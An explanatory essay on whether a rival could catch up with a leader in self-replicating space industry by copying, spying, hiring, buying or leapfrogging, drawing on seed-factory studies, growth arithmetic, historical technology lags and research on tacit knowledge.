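# Catching up with a leader in self-replicating space industry: copying, espionage, recruitment, purchase and leapfrogging

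## What would a lead in self-replicating industry be, and what would a follower have to copy?

A self-replicating industry can enlarge itself from raw materials. Its mines supply refineries, the refineries supply workshops, and the workshops build more of all three. Earth's economy, including its people, already does this, though slowly. Since the 1940s mathematicians and engineers have asked whether machines could do it alone. Many of their proposals place the machines on the Moon or among the asteroids, where rock and sunlight are free but human labour and anything brought from Earth are very expensive.

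A self-replicating space industry would grow by doubling, so whoever started first could reach many times their starting size before a rival began. That rival, the follower, might try to close the gap without repeating the leader's history by stealing designs, capturing machines, hiring engineers or AI systems, buying starter equipment, or waiting and building something better. Nobody has built such an industry, so the evidence comes from engineering studies, growth arithmetic and the history of other technologies that people have copied, and it applies only partly.

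### Replicators and seed factories

A replicator is a machine, or a set of machines, that can build working copies of itself from raw materials. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic by imagining a machine in a "sea" of spare parts, with a tape of instructions. The machine picks up parts, checks each one against the tape, joins the right ones into a second machine, copies the tape into it and switches it on. Because the instructions are separate from the hardware, a follower could obtain them as a file but would still need physical equipment such as a smelter.

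Von Neumann assumed that his self-replicating machine would be supplied with parts. In 1980, a team at a ten-week NASA summer study looked at how to make the parts from lunar soil. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, edited by Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), describes the team's plan. It centres on a seed factory, the smallest package of equipment from which a self-replicating industry can grow. The team's seed weighs 100 tonnes and unfolds into a disc 120 metres across over the year after landing. Five robots melt soil into basalt slabs for the floor while others strip-mine a ring-shaped pit around the edge. A chemical plant leaches the soil with hydrofluoric acid to extract its elements. A fabrication sector casts and laser-cuts parts, which robots assemble into machines. A canopy of solar cells covers the whole factory, which grows by adding new machines at its rim.

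The 100-tonne figure is more a round number than a calculated result. The team chose it partly because it roughly matched the payload of four Apollo missions, partly because the type of chemical plant they wanted cannot be scaled down below about one tonne, and partly because it fell between earlier guesses. Their subsystem estimates add up to between 63 and 146 tonnes, with a power demand of 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts. They chose a replication time of one year in much the same way, and they described the design as a proof of principle.

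Growth then follows from the doubling time (D), the time a replicating industry takes to double its productive capacity. The team allowed one working year for unpacking and a doubling in each later working year, which gives 512 seed-equivalents and 51,200 tonnes of output a year by the tenth working year. They also calculated a faster case, in which every existing unit helps to build the next. With N units at work, the next one takes 1/N of a working year, so reaching N units takes 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N working years. Capacity then grows about 2.7-fold per working year, and annual output passes a million tonnes in the tenth. The team's growth table counts two calendar years for each working year, so D is two calendar years in the plain case and about 17 months in the fast one.

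### Closure and vitamin parts

All of this depends on closure, the share of a replicator's own parts, materials and processes that it can supply itself, usually given as a percentage of mass. A component that the replicator needs but cannot make, such as a computer chip, is called a vitamin part and must come from outside. Closure also covers energy and control, so a factory that runs on instructions from Earth has incomplete closure of information even if it makes all its own parts.

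Closing the gaps is slow because each machine that fills one gap has parts that may open another. The list of parts never ends if producing each part requires, on average, more than one new part, but it settles at a finite size if the average is less than one. Freitas and Gilbreath's team proposed an iterative procedure that checks whether the factory can make every part, then whether it can make enough of them, and then whether it can make them fast enough. They conceded that the procedure was cumbersome and wrote that nobody knew the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy.

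For raw materials they could do better, with a formula:

R = O / (E × I)

Here O is an element's share of the finished machine, I is its share of the lunar soil, E is the efficiency of extraction (they used 0.93 throughout), and R is the mass of soil the factory must process for each kilogram of machine. Iron makes up 13.2% of the soil on the dark lunar plains, so a machine that is 12% iron needs about one kilogram of soil per kilogram. Carbon makes up about 0.01%, so a machine that is 1% carbon would need about 100 kilograms. Since one batch of soil can yield several elements in turn, the element scarcest relative to need determines R for the whole factory.

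The team ran this calculation for three lists of elements. A factory built from 18 elements reaches full closure at 45 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product. A list of 28 elements, based on what Americans consumed in 1968, needs 1,631 kilograms, and one of 84 elements needs 2,984. But all three pass 90% closure at between 2 and 14 kilograms, so the team advised that it may be cheaper to stop at 90–95% and ship the rest from Earth, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. Philip Metzger, a physicist who later worked on the problem at NASA, thought the 1980 design would achieve less. Metzger (2016), in *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity*, put its closure at 80%, which would mean shipping 20 tonnes from Earth for every 100-tonne copy.

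Landing 100 tonnes and getting all of it to work at once is a poor way to begin. Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016), in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, proposed starting with about 7.7 tonnes of equipment that cannot replicate itself: small excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a solar-cell maker, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots controlled remotely from Earth. The second generation, which this equipment builds, is worse than the first because crude alloys make the machines two and a half times as heavy. Later generations make up for this loss in quality. Earth sends whole robots at first, then boxes of electronics, then only chips, while the share of electronics made on the Moon rises from 90% in the third generation to 100% in the sixth. Ice at the lunar poles supplies the carbon, hydrogen and nitrogen that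 ordinary lunar soil lacks.

In their spreadsheet model, with manufacturing at half speed, 12 tonnes landed over about 20 years grow into 156 tonnes of industry with 60 robots. At full speed, 41 landed tonnes grow into as much as 40,000 tonnes, with up to 100,000 robots. Metzger later gave the full-speed result as 42 tonnes growing to as much as 100,000 tonnes. He may have mistakenly given the number of robots as the tonnage, so the original figure is safer to use.

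The model's results depend heavily on ordinary engineering assumptions. Commercial 3D printers of the time deposited 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms an hour, not the 0.5 assumed in the model, and at the real speed each generation could take ten years instead of the two in the main cases. Cutting the share of time with solar power from 70% to 40% shrinks the final industry by more than a factor of ten. If robots work at a third of the assumed speed, the landed mass rises to about 83 tonnes. If the lunar industry never makes its own chips, shipments from Earth grow exponentially along with it. Metzger also admitted that the model might prove far too simple without people on site to repair broken hardware.

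Metzger and colleagues avoided the word "self-replicator" for their scheme. They expected something closer to an ordinary economy, in which specialised sites trade with one another and perhaps a single laboratory makes chips for the entire Moon. A follower who captured one site, or even several, might therefore have nothing that could reproduce on its own.

### Where things stand

Freitas and Gilbreath's team laid out a sequence of demonstrations. A robot first builds a copy of itself from supplied parts, and the copy must then build another, to show that the ability has passed on. Next the robot makes other useful products as well. It then has to work from only metal bars, sheets and ingots, and finally from only ores and soil. No self-replicating factory exists, and industry has reached roughly the first step. Metzger cites a factory of the Japanese company Fanuc in which robots build about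 50 robots in a 24-hour shift and can run without supervision for up to 30 days. People still work in the mines, smelters and chip plants that supply it.

On 4 August 2026 Elon Musk told investors that SpaceX, his rocket company, would build satellite factories on the Moon with largely robotic staff, and would do so "faster than you think". Kovac (2026), in *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon*, reported the call and noted that Musk's timelines do not always hold. Patrick Suermann, a professor of construction science at Texas A&M University, told Kovac that the idea was reasonable, since satellites need less fuel to leave the Moon than to leave the Earth. He also pointed to NASA's plan for a permanent lunar base with a nuclear reactor by 2032. SpaceX entered the competition for $10 billion of NASA contracts to build that base in November, according to Osmonbekov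 (2026), in *Elon Musk wants to build AI satellite factories on the moon*. A satellite factory would be a replicator only if it could also make most of another factory, and the plan Kovac describes does not go that far. But a company with a working plant on the Moon, its own rockets and a reason to expand would be well placed to try to build one that could.

### What a follower would need

Suppose that somebody succeeds. To start a comparable industry, a follower would have to obtain the following.

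- Designs for the machines. Shubov (2021), in *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System*, guessed that the system for shaping and assembling parts could take hundreds of thousands of expert-years to design. Elsewhere in the same paper the figure for the manufacturing chain is tens of thousands. Even the lower number means a thousand engineers at work for ten years or more.
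- Closure know-how, the knowledge of which parts, processes, tolerances and order of construction make a replicator able to copy itself. A drawing of a furnace does not include it. Someone has to know that this alloy will do for that bearing, and which machine to build first when each needs parts from the other.
- Vitamin parts, from a supplier who is willing to sell or from the follower's own chip plants and precision workshops.
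- Launch and power. Each kilogram landed near the lunar poles requires about four in low Earth orbit, so a 12-tonne programme means 48 tonnes launched and a 100-tonne seed means 400. Metzger estimated $17 billion to $60 billion for 12 to 42 tonnes of hardware if every tonne cost as much as the International Space Station did, and expected the real cost to be far lower. The first set of machines in the bootstrapping model draws about 64 kilowatts, the 1980 seed nominally 1.7 megawatts.
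- Operators, or AI that can replace them. People on Earth can run lunar robots despite a signal delay of about two and a half seconds, but the workforce has to grow with the number of robots, and labour costs then put a ceiling on the industry.
- A site. Some high ground near the poles has sunlight for perhaps 70% of the time, against 40% nearer the equator, and the ice lies at the poles as well.

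Some of what a follower would have to copy is explicit knowledge, which can be written down or drawn, and so stolen or sent as a file. The rest is tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that people and teams have not written down or cannot. Closure know-how is probably a mixture, and how much of it is tacit is one of the main uncertainties about catching up. General descriptions are certainly not scarce. The 1980 design, including its mass tables, has been in print since 1982 and has not enabled anyone to build a replicator.

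A follower that spies on the leader mostly gets explicit knowledge. It can reverse engineer a captured or purchased machine, taking it apart to work out how to make one. Recruits bring their own share of the leader's tacit knowledge. A complete seed factory, if the leader would sell one, would provide nearly everything. What the follower gains in each case depends on its absorptive capacity, meaning the industrial base, skills and institutions it needs to use what it obtains. Technological diffusion is the spread of a technology from its first users to others by any route. Leapfrogging means skipping the leader's machine and overtaking with a later, better one.

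### Doubling time and the size of a lead

How far a delay sets a follower back depends on how fast the leader's industry is doubling. Recent estimates of the doubling time are for industry on Earth, and they assume AI that can do the thinking and direct the robots.

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), written by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, uses two rough methods to estimate how quickly industrial capital could double. In 2022, US manufacturing held physical capital worth about twice the value it added in a year, so capital that made only more capital would double in about two years. They reckon that running factories around the clock would offset the cost of labour, and that good AI management might speed things up two- to fourfold, which brings the doubling time to a year or less. The second method, which they trust less, starts from how soon a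 humanoid robot could pay for itself. A robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year would take five months. But at that pace new factories would have to be built in weeks, and after allowing for this and for savings on human staff, they again arrive at about a year.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) used much finer data. The US government publishes tables of what each of 402 industries buys from every other, and of the equipment and buildings each one holds. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, replaced human workers with robots and chips, which the economy also had to produce. Binder then calculated the fastest rate at which the system could grow if it reinvested all its output, also using von Neumann's method. It would double roughly every year, or in well under two years with construction delays included. If it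 reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months.

The agreement between the two estimates is weaker support than it looks, because Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder with helping to suggest their first method. Neither estimate is about the Moon, where a young industry would lack most of the Earth's 402 industries. Binder also found that the doubling time is closer to two years without fossil fuels, which the Moon doesn't have. The lunar studies give doubling times in the same broad range, but these are closer to assumptions. The 1980 team chose its figure, while Metzger and colleagues extrapolated that the industry would triple every year once it had left the Moon for the asteroids, which makes D a little under eight months.

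Doubling times may later become much shorter. Forethought expects the robot population to double between one and five times before better technology doubles its growth rate, and puts the shortest eventual doubling time at days or weeks. It bases this limit on biology, since fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. These examples show that small animals with brains can reproduce quickly, but they are much weaker evidence about machines that must also be able to rebuild a chip plant.

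The size of a lead follows from two numbers. Let both sides begin with a seed of capacity S and double every D years, and let the lag (L) be the time between the leader's start and the follower's start with comparable technology. At time t the leader has S × 2^(t/D) and the follower has S × 2^((t − L)/D). Divide the first by the second, and both S and t drop out:

leader's capacity ÷ follower's capacity = 2^(L/D)

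| Lag (L) | D = 2 years | D = 1 year | D = 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.4 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 years | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 4 years | 4 | 16 | 256 |
| 10 years | 32 | 1,024 | about 1 million |

Halving the doubling time D squares the size ratio between leader and follower. With a four-year lag, the leader is 16 times larger if D is 1 year and 256 times larger if D is 6 months. Because D is still uncertain, the value of a lead is very uncertain too.

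Because t has dropped out, a follower that grows at the same rate as the leader stays behind by the same ratio. Metzger and colleagues had this in mind when they warned that the first nation to control such an industry would have a "perpetual lead" over any nation that began second. The warning holds only while the growth rates are equal, and a follower with a generation of machines that doubled faster would eventually catch up.

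Copying shortens L. Suppose the leader spends fifteen years on design and testing before its first seed lands, and a follower begins its own programme that day. If the follower has to repeat the fifteen years, then at D = 1 year the leader will be almost 33,000 times larger when the follower's seed starts running. If the follower obtains everything it needs and lands a seed in two years, the leader will be four times larger. Even a perfect copy leaves the follower behind by the number of doublings the leader completed before the follower's seed was running.

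## How long have leaders kept strategic technologies to themselves?

The longer a leader goes without a rival, the more doublings it completes before the first rival starts. The history of other strategic technologies gives some idea of how long leaders usually stay alone. In the table below, the lag runs from the first holder's success to the second's. Some technologies have two rows because the lag depends on what counts as success.

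| Technology | First holder | Second holder | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greek fire | Byzantium, 670s | perhaps nobody | about 500 years |
| Atomic bomb, first test | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 months |
| Hydrogen bomb, counting the Soviet test of 1953 | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 | 9 months |
| Hydrogen bomb, counting the Soviet test of 1955 | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, November 1955 | 36 months |
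| Satellite in orbit | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Intercontinental missile, full-range flight | Soviet Union, August 1957 | United States, November 1958 | 15 months |
| Intercontinental missile, deployed | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | about 4 months |
| Stealth combat aircraft, first flight | United States, June 1981 | Russia, January 2010 | about 29 years |
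| Stealth combat aircraft, in service | United States, October 1983 | China, 2017 | about 34 years |
| Orbital rocket booster, landing | SpaceX, December 2015 | Blue Origin, November 2025 | 119 months |
| Orbital rocket booster, second flight | SpaceX, March 2017 | Blue Origin, April 2026 | 109 months |

### What counts as catching up

The Soviet lag on the hydrogen bomb is harder to measure because it depends on which tests are compared. On 1 November 1952 the United States tested a device in which a fission bomb ignited a separate stage of fusion fuel, with a yield of about 10 megatons. The Soviet device tested 9 months later, in August 1953, also burned fusion fuel, but in layers wrapped around a fission core. Most of its 400 kilotons came from fission, and the design could not be made much more powerful. The Soviet Union tested a two-stage bomb in November 1955, 36 months after the American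 device. But the American device weighed more than 70 tonnes with its refrigeration equipment and was useless as a weapon. The lag was 21 months if counted from the first American test of a two-stage bomb with solid fuel, in March 1954.

Which country led in intercontinental missiles depends on whether the measure is full-range flight or deployment. The Soviet R-7 flew its full range in August 1957, the year AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* gives for it, and the American Atlas did so in November 1958. But the United States was the first to have an intercontinental missile deployed and ready to fire.

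Replicators would raise the same problem. A robot that copies itself from supplied parts is a much smaller achievement than a factory that grows from ore, and a follower might announce the robot when the leader already had the factory. The lag in the growth formula ends only when the follower has a seed that doubles about as fast as the leader's.

### Bostrom's six races

The philosopher Nick Bostrom compiled a similar list for *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines that become far more intelligent than people. Bostrom wanted to know whether one AI project could get far enough ahead of the others to dominate the world. The list covers six technologies that both superpowers wanted for military or symbolic reasons, and gives the dates when up to ten countries acquired them. Its main entries are as follows.

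| Technology | United States | Soviet Union | Gap | Third holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 1945 | 1949 | 49 months | UK, 1952 |
| Fusion bomb | 1952 | 1953 | 36 months | UK, 1957 |
| Satellite launch | 1958 | 1957 | 4 months | France, 1965 |
| Human spaceflight | 1961 | 1961 | 1 month | China, 2003 |
| Intercontinental missile | 1959 | 1960 | 4 months | UK, 1968 (bought from the US) |
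| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | 1970 | 1975 | 60 months | UK, 1979 |

Some of the gaps are debatable, and Bostrom conceded that such gaps are often somewhat arbitrary. The table gives 1953 for the Soviet fusion bomb, but the 36-month gap fits the Soviet test of 1955, which a note in the book describes as the country's first "true" fusion bomb. The one-month gap for human spaceflight is the time between Yuri Gagarin's orbit of the Earth in April 1961 and Alan Shepard's 15-minute suborbital flight that May. No American reached orbit until February 1962, ten months after Gagarin.

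Bostrom concluded that the leader in a strategically significant project is typically a few months to a few years ahead. Whether that is a long time depends on how fast the technology improves once it works. If an AI could go from roughly human ability to far beyond it within weeks, the first project would almost certainly finish this transition before another began it. If the transition took decades, several projects would probably go through it at the same time. At speeds in between, either could happen, and even a small lead might be decisive. Bostrom imagined a transition that takes a year, with nine months of slow progress followed by three of explosive progress. A project six months ahead would then finish three months before its rival reached the explosive phase.

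Bostrom also doubted that copying always helps the follower. A racing cyclist close behind another gets shelter from the wind, but loses it by dropping too far back. Similarly, a follower with much older technology may be unable to use what it learns about the leader's latest. Rivals of a space industry several machine generations ahead could have this problem even if the leader kept nothing secret.

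### How quickly commercial secrets leak

The standard evidence for ordinary business is a survey of 100 American firms by the economist Edwin Mansfield, published in 1985. Rivals generally knew within 12 to 18 months that a firm had decided to develop something. They knew in detail within about a year what a new product or process was and how it worked.

These figures measure how long information took to leak, and a rival that had the information still had to build something. They are also averages for commercial firms in peacetime. A guarded government programme would probably leak more slowly, though Soviet spies in the American bomb programme passed on a great deal of information despite its security.

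Even so, Mansfield's figure for development decisions matters a lot for a long project. If a replicator takes a thousand engineers a decade to design, the low end of Shubov's guesses, competitors would probably know about it for most of that time. They could start their own programmes long before the leader's first seed landed, and L would then be much shorter than the leader's development time.

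### The same lags with a replicator

The table puts four of the lags into the growth formula, 2^(L/D).

| Lag | Leader's size relative to follower, D = 1 year | D = 1 month |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite, 4 months | 1.3 | 16 |
| Product details in Mansfield's survey, 12 months | 2 | 4,096 |
| Two-stage hydrogen bomb, 36 months | 8 | about 69 billion |
| Atomic bomb, 49 months | 17 | about 560 trillion |

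Four years is a short monopoly by historical standards. If the industry doubled every year, a follower four years behind would be in a bad position but perhaps not a hopeless one. If it doubled every month, the leader would become thousands of times larger in just the year that product details took to leak. But nobody expects a young lunar industry to grow nearly that fast at first.

The largest numbers in the table are impossible on the Moon because the leader would run out of sunlight. The seed factory in the 1980 NASA design needs 1.7 megawatts. After 33 doublings, its descendants would need all the sunlight that falls on the Moon, about 13 million gigawatts. At one doubling a month, that would take less than three years. A follower that arrived a year later would have little use for the formula because it would struggle to find anywhere to build.

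This arithmetic is also relevant to an objection to Bostrom by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. KatjaGrace (2014) included it in *Superintelligence 7*, a summary of Bostrom's chapter for a reading group. Christiano argued that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, or at least through a country or wartime alliance. He said a small group with an advantage still does research more slowly than everyone else combined, and usually gains more by selling or leasing its technology than by hoarding it. To outcompete the rest of the world, a team with a billion-dollar budget would need a roughly 10,000-fold rise in productivity, which he thought conceivable but unlikely.

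A replicator might grow 10,000-fold without a jump. That takes a little over 13 doublings, or about 13 years at D = 1 year and 13 months at D = 1 month. Of the eleven lags in the first table, only those for Greek fire and stealth aircraft are longer than 13 years, but eight are longer than 13 months. So Christiano's argument holds up fairly well if the industry doubles every year, and much less well if it doubles every month. The argument also assumes that the leader wants to sell to customers, but a leader that can build whatever it needs may not care much about selling.

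### Leads that lasted for decades or centuries

Greek fire was a burning liquid that the Byzantine navy sprayed at enemy ships from the 670s. Historians still argue about its ingredients. The emperors let only a few people know the recipe, and in the tenth century Constantine VII advised his son to tell any foreigner who asked for it that an angel had revealed it for Christians alone. In 812 the Bulgars captured 36 of the bronze tubes used to spray it and a good supply of the liquid, but no surviving record shows them using either. They had little use for a naval weapon, and perhaps none of them knew how to heat and pump the liquid.

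It is less clear how far other rivals got. Arab fleets had their own incendiaries and seem to have shot some through tubes. The Byzantines no longer seem to have had a working version by 1204, when crusaders attacked Constantinople from the sea and took it. The 500 years in the table are therefore a rough upper figure, because rivals may have partly copied the secret and the Byzantines eventually lost it.

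Stealth aircraft, by contrast, were designed using openly published theory. In 1962 a Soviet physicist, Pyotr Ufimtsev, published a way of calculating how radar waves scatter from edges. Engineers at the American company Lockheed read it in translation and used it to design the aircraft that led to the F-117. The Soviet Union itself never fielded a stealth aircraft. After it collapsed in 1991, Russia had little money to try, so the United States' three-decade lead was partly luck.

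Landing and reusing rocket boosters is the most recent case, and it matters directly because a follower would want cheap launch to get its seed to the Moon. The entries in the table cover boosters that fly back under engine power, unlike the Space Shuttle's boosters, which NASA had reused decades earlier after they parachuted into the sea. SpaceX was alone in this for almost ten years, while it streamed its landings live.

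Blue Origin, the American rocket company founded by Jeff Bezos, ended the monopoly on 13 November 2025, when it recovered the booster of its New Glenn rocket at the second attempt (Wicho, 2025, *Blue Origin consigue recuperar la primera etapa de su cohete New Glenn*). It flew and landed a New Glenn booster for a second time on 19 April 2026, but the satellite on board did not reach its planned orbit (Wicho, 2026, *Falla el tercer lanzamiento de un New Glenn de Blue Origin*).

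China came next, ten and a half years after SpaceX. On 10 July 2026 the state-built Long March 10B lowered its booster into a net on a platform at sea. It was the rocket's maiden flight, and nobody else had recovered a booster so well on a first launch, according to *China's long march to reusable rocketry hits another milestone* (Billings, 2026). On 19 August the private company LandSpace landed its Zhuque-3 booster on legs, and it hoped to fly the booster again within six months (Chang, 2026, *LandSpace eyes Zhuque-3 refly within 6 months*). Neither Chinese booster had flown again by 6 December, according to *China Recovered Two Rockets in 40 Days* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026). By late 2026 Blue Origin had matched SpaceX in both landing and reusing boosters, but China had only landed them.

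Learning to reuse a rocket after landing it is largely a matter of experience. LandSpace took apart its nine recovered engines, overhauled and test-fired them, and in November cleared them all for another flight. Jiao Yamin, one of the managers, told Chu (*All 9 recovered engines from China's Zhuque-3 reusable rocket pass acceptance tests*, 2026) that the hardest decision was how much to inspect, and that knowing which parts to open and which to leave alone "only comes from real flight data". A follower with every drawing of a SpaceX engine would still have to learn this, unless it also obtained SpaceX's maintenance records or recruited the people who wrote them.

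Money also explains some of the delay. Reuse pays only if a rocket flies often, and for decades launches were too expensive for anyone to want many of them. *Outsourcing the final frontier* (Marcuzzi and Terzi, 2026) describes how SpaceX created the demand by becoming its own customer. It built the Starlink satellite network, which accounted for 72% of its launches in 2025. A rival without such a network had much less reason to copy the reusable rocket.

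### A first specimen and production at scale

The 119 months in the table end with Blue Origin's first landing of a New Glenn booster, but SpaceX's lead in launching continued after that. SpaceX had already made 532 successful landings by then. On 28 May 2026 a New Glenn exploded on its launch pad during an engine test (Spaceflight Now, *Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket explodes during prelaunch testing at Cape Canaveral*, 2026), and Blue Origin's target for flying again is January 2027 (EconoTimes, *Blue Origin Targets January 2027 for Next New Glenn Flight, Reuters Reports*, 2026). By Marcuzzi and Terzi's count, SpaceX's share of all the mass launched into orbit rose from under 10% in 2014 to nearly 80% in 2025.

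Nuclear weapons followed the same pattern. When the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, the United States had about 170 by the usual estimates. In 1955 the Soviet Union had about 200 and the United States about 2,400, and the Soviet stockpile did not become larger until the late 1970s. Most of the effort in making a bomb goes into producing the fissile material. Ord (2022) estimates in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that separating uranium isotopes took about 60% of the Manhattan Project's budget. One separation method, gaseous diffusion, took 27% of the budget, and nearly nine tenths of that was spent on building the plant.

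A replicator should shorten the time between the first working specimen and large-scale production, because the first specimen is the factory that makes the rest. A follower that got a good seed running could skip decades of ordinary factory building. But its first seed will probably have early faults. If the follower's seed doubles every 18 months while the leader's doubles every 12, the follower keeps falling further behind even after the official lag has ended.

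### How far to trust the lists

The gaps in a list like Bostrom's depend on which cases are chosen, and races between superpowers are an unusual group. Both sides wanted the technology badly and could afford it, which tends to make the gaps short. Bostrom's six races don't include silk-making, which according to tradition China kept to itself for more than two thousand years, or extreme-ultraviolet machines for printing advanced chips, for which the Dutch company ASML has had no commercial rival for years.

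Some leads go unnoticed because they stay secret. In the early 1970s, British government cryptographers discovered the main ideas of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange coded messages without first sharing a key. Academics rediscovered these ideas in 1976 and 1978, but Britain didn't reveal that it had been first until 1997. If the academics had never found them, Britain's lead would have lasted far longer, and probably nobody would have included it in a list of such leads.

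A table of second holders also records only the quickest follower for each technology. The forum post *some examples of technology timelines* counts 34 countries that have tried to get a nuclear bomb and 9 that have succeeded. Bostrom's table lists ten, including South Africa, which later dismantled its weapons. The nine that followed the United States did so after a median of 29 years, ranging from 4 for the Soviet Union to 61 for North Korea. The American lead therefore lasted 49 months against its quickest rival, and most of the other countries that tried never got a bomb. With only a few serious competitors in space, the quickest follower might well be slower than the Soviet Union.

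A follower may start long before the leader finishes. According to Ord, the Soviet Union had an official nuclear programme from 1939. It lost priority after the German invasion in 1941 and resumed on a small scale in 1943. All five major powers of the Second World War tried to make a bomb. After the discovery of fission, three scientists or teams independently saw the possibility of a chain reaction within about a week. The Americans overlooked the need for fast neutrons in a uranium bomb until British scientists told them about it. The 49 months are therefore the gap between the finishing dates of two programmes that had overlapped for years. The Soviet bomb took ten years from the programme's start in 1939, or six from its restart. The satellite programmes also overlapped, as both governments had announced in the summer of 1955 that they planned to launch one.

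This makes the short lags a poor guide to how long a rival would need if it started from nothing when the leader's seed began to grow, but a better guide for a rival already working on its own design. Even a rival that starts early can still take a long time. Blue Origin landed New Shepard, a small rocket that reaches space but not orbit, in November 2015, a month before SpaceX landed its first orbital booster. Blue Origin took another ten years to land an orbital booster of its own.

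Rivals who did not try distort the figures in the opposite direction, by making a technology look harder to copy than it is. Europe's Ariane 6 first flew in 2024, nine years after SpaceX's first landing, as a single-use rocket because its designers had decided against reuse. A leader in self-replicating industry could benefit from this kind of scepticism for years while it was designing its seed, but could hardly count on it once the seed was visibly doubling. The Soviet bomb programme had about 20 scientists and 30 support staff in 1943, but within two weeks of Hiroshima Stalin had set up a special committee to build the bomb as fast as possible.

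## Why do stolen designs so often fail to give a working system?

When Stalin set up a committee in August 1945 to build an atomic bomb, Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, had already given Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the first American bomb. The Soviet team set out to copy it. Although the project had top priority and some of the best physicists in Europe, the copy took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original, according to MacKenzie and Spinardi's *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*.

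Part of the reason was that the Soviet Union had to build a plutonium industry in a country devastated by war. But Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi of the University of Edinburgh think the plans were also incomplete in a way that better spying could not have fixed, because the people at Los Alamos had skills they had never written down.

### Where the idea comes from

The term "tacit knowledge" comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who had emigrated to Britain, and the idea began as a political argument. Dennis explains in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that Polanyi feared state control of science, which he had seen in Nazi Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union and which some British scientists were starting to recommend. He answered that "we can know more than we can tell". If much of a scientist's knowledge is personal skill, officials can never possess it, so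 they should not try to direct research. A state that cannot acquire its own scientists' skill will presumably find it even harder to acquire another country's.

Dennis gives the example of the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator. Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley published many papers about it in the 1930s, but builders elsewhere often failed unless one of Lawrence's students worked with them. Merle Tuve, one of the best experimental physicists of the time, brought in a Berkeley graduate when he decided to build one in Washington.

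### Seven laboratories and a laser

The best-known study of the problem began in 1970, when Harry Collins, a sociology student, visited laboratories at the University of Essex looking for a thesis topic. According to Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), he chose a group that was trying to reproduce a new laser. The TEA ("transversely excited atmospheric") laser ran on carbon dioxide at atmospheric pressure, about twice the pressure anyone else had managed. A Canadian defence laboratory had kept it secret for two years before announcing it early in 1970. The laser cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

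Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, found seven British laboratories that had built or were trying to build a TEA laser, and later interviewed five more in North America. Much had been published on the subject by then, and several people had tried to build the laser from written sources alone, but nobody he spoke to had succeeded that way. Those who succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with a laboratory that had a working laser. Many failed after their first visit and had to ask again. The teacher also had to have built one. In two cases people tried to learn from someone who had all the particulars but no laser, and they failed. Another group built what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, could not find out why it didn't work, and gave up.

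Some of this was ordinary secrecy between competing laboratories. One scientist admitted to telling visitors the truth but not the whole truth. A spy could have got round that by stealing the notes, but the builders did not fully understand their own lasers either. One builder had four theories of how the device worked that contradicted one another.

For example, one laboratory passed on the shape of the electrodes as a set of equations, and gave the impression that they had to be machined very exactly. The equations were correct, but a reader could not tell from them how little the exact shape mattered. One British laboratory found the electrodes impossible to make. Another filed them roughly to shape using templates, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both versions worked. Collins reckoned that the first British laboratory could have saved perhaps six months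 and £2,000 by talking to its neighbours.

Collins admitted he had probably picked an unusually good case for his argument, since the field was new and so much of the work was practical. The Canadians were also replaceable, because a British defence laboratory and a French one were at most six months behind them in building the more advanced version.

His later example took much longer. Physicists at Moscow State University reported around 1980 that a sapphire crystal vibrates for a very long time after being set ringing, which would make sapphire a good material for the mirrors in gravitational-wave detectors. Western groups could not reproduce the measurement until the summer of 1999. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, describes how a team at Glasgow University learned to do it from a Russian visitor. He hung the crystal from a silk thread that he had greased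 by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow team found that only some people had the right kind of skin, and began recording in its notebooks whose grease was on which thread. It mainly learned patience. The team used to accept a figure after a morning of consistent results, whereas the Russian would make tiny adjustments for days before he believed one.

Collins divides what people pick up on such visits into five kinds, some easier to steal than others. Stolen notebooks could contain both tricks that the owner hides on purpose and details that the owner never thinks to mention. A video might show things that are hard to put into words but easy to demonstrate, such as how much grease is enough. A file would contain the last two kinds only by accident: habits that matter although nobody has noticed them, and abilities, such as speaking one's own language, that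 people use without knowing how they do it.

### The evidence from the bomb programmes

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that nuclear weapons depend on the same kind of skill as greasing a thread, even though building them takes a national programme with thousands of staff. If every country stopped designing the weapons and trained no successors, they wrote, the weapons would in a limited sense be "uninvented". A later generation with all the documents would still have to do something closer to reinventing them than to copying them.

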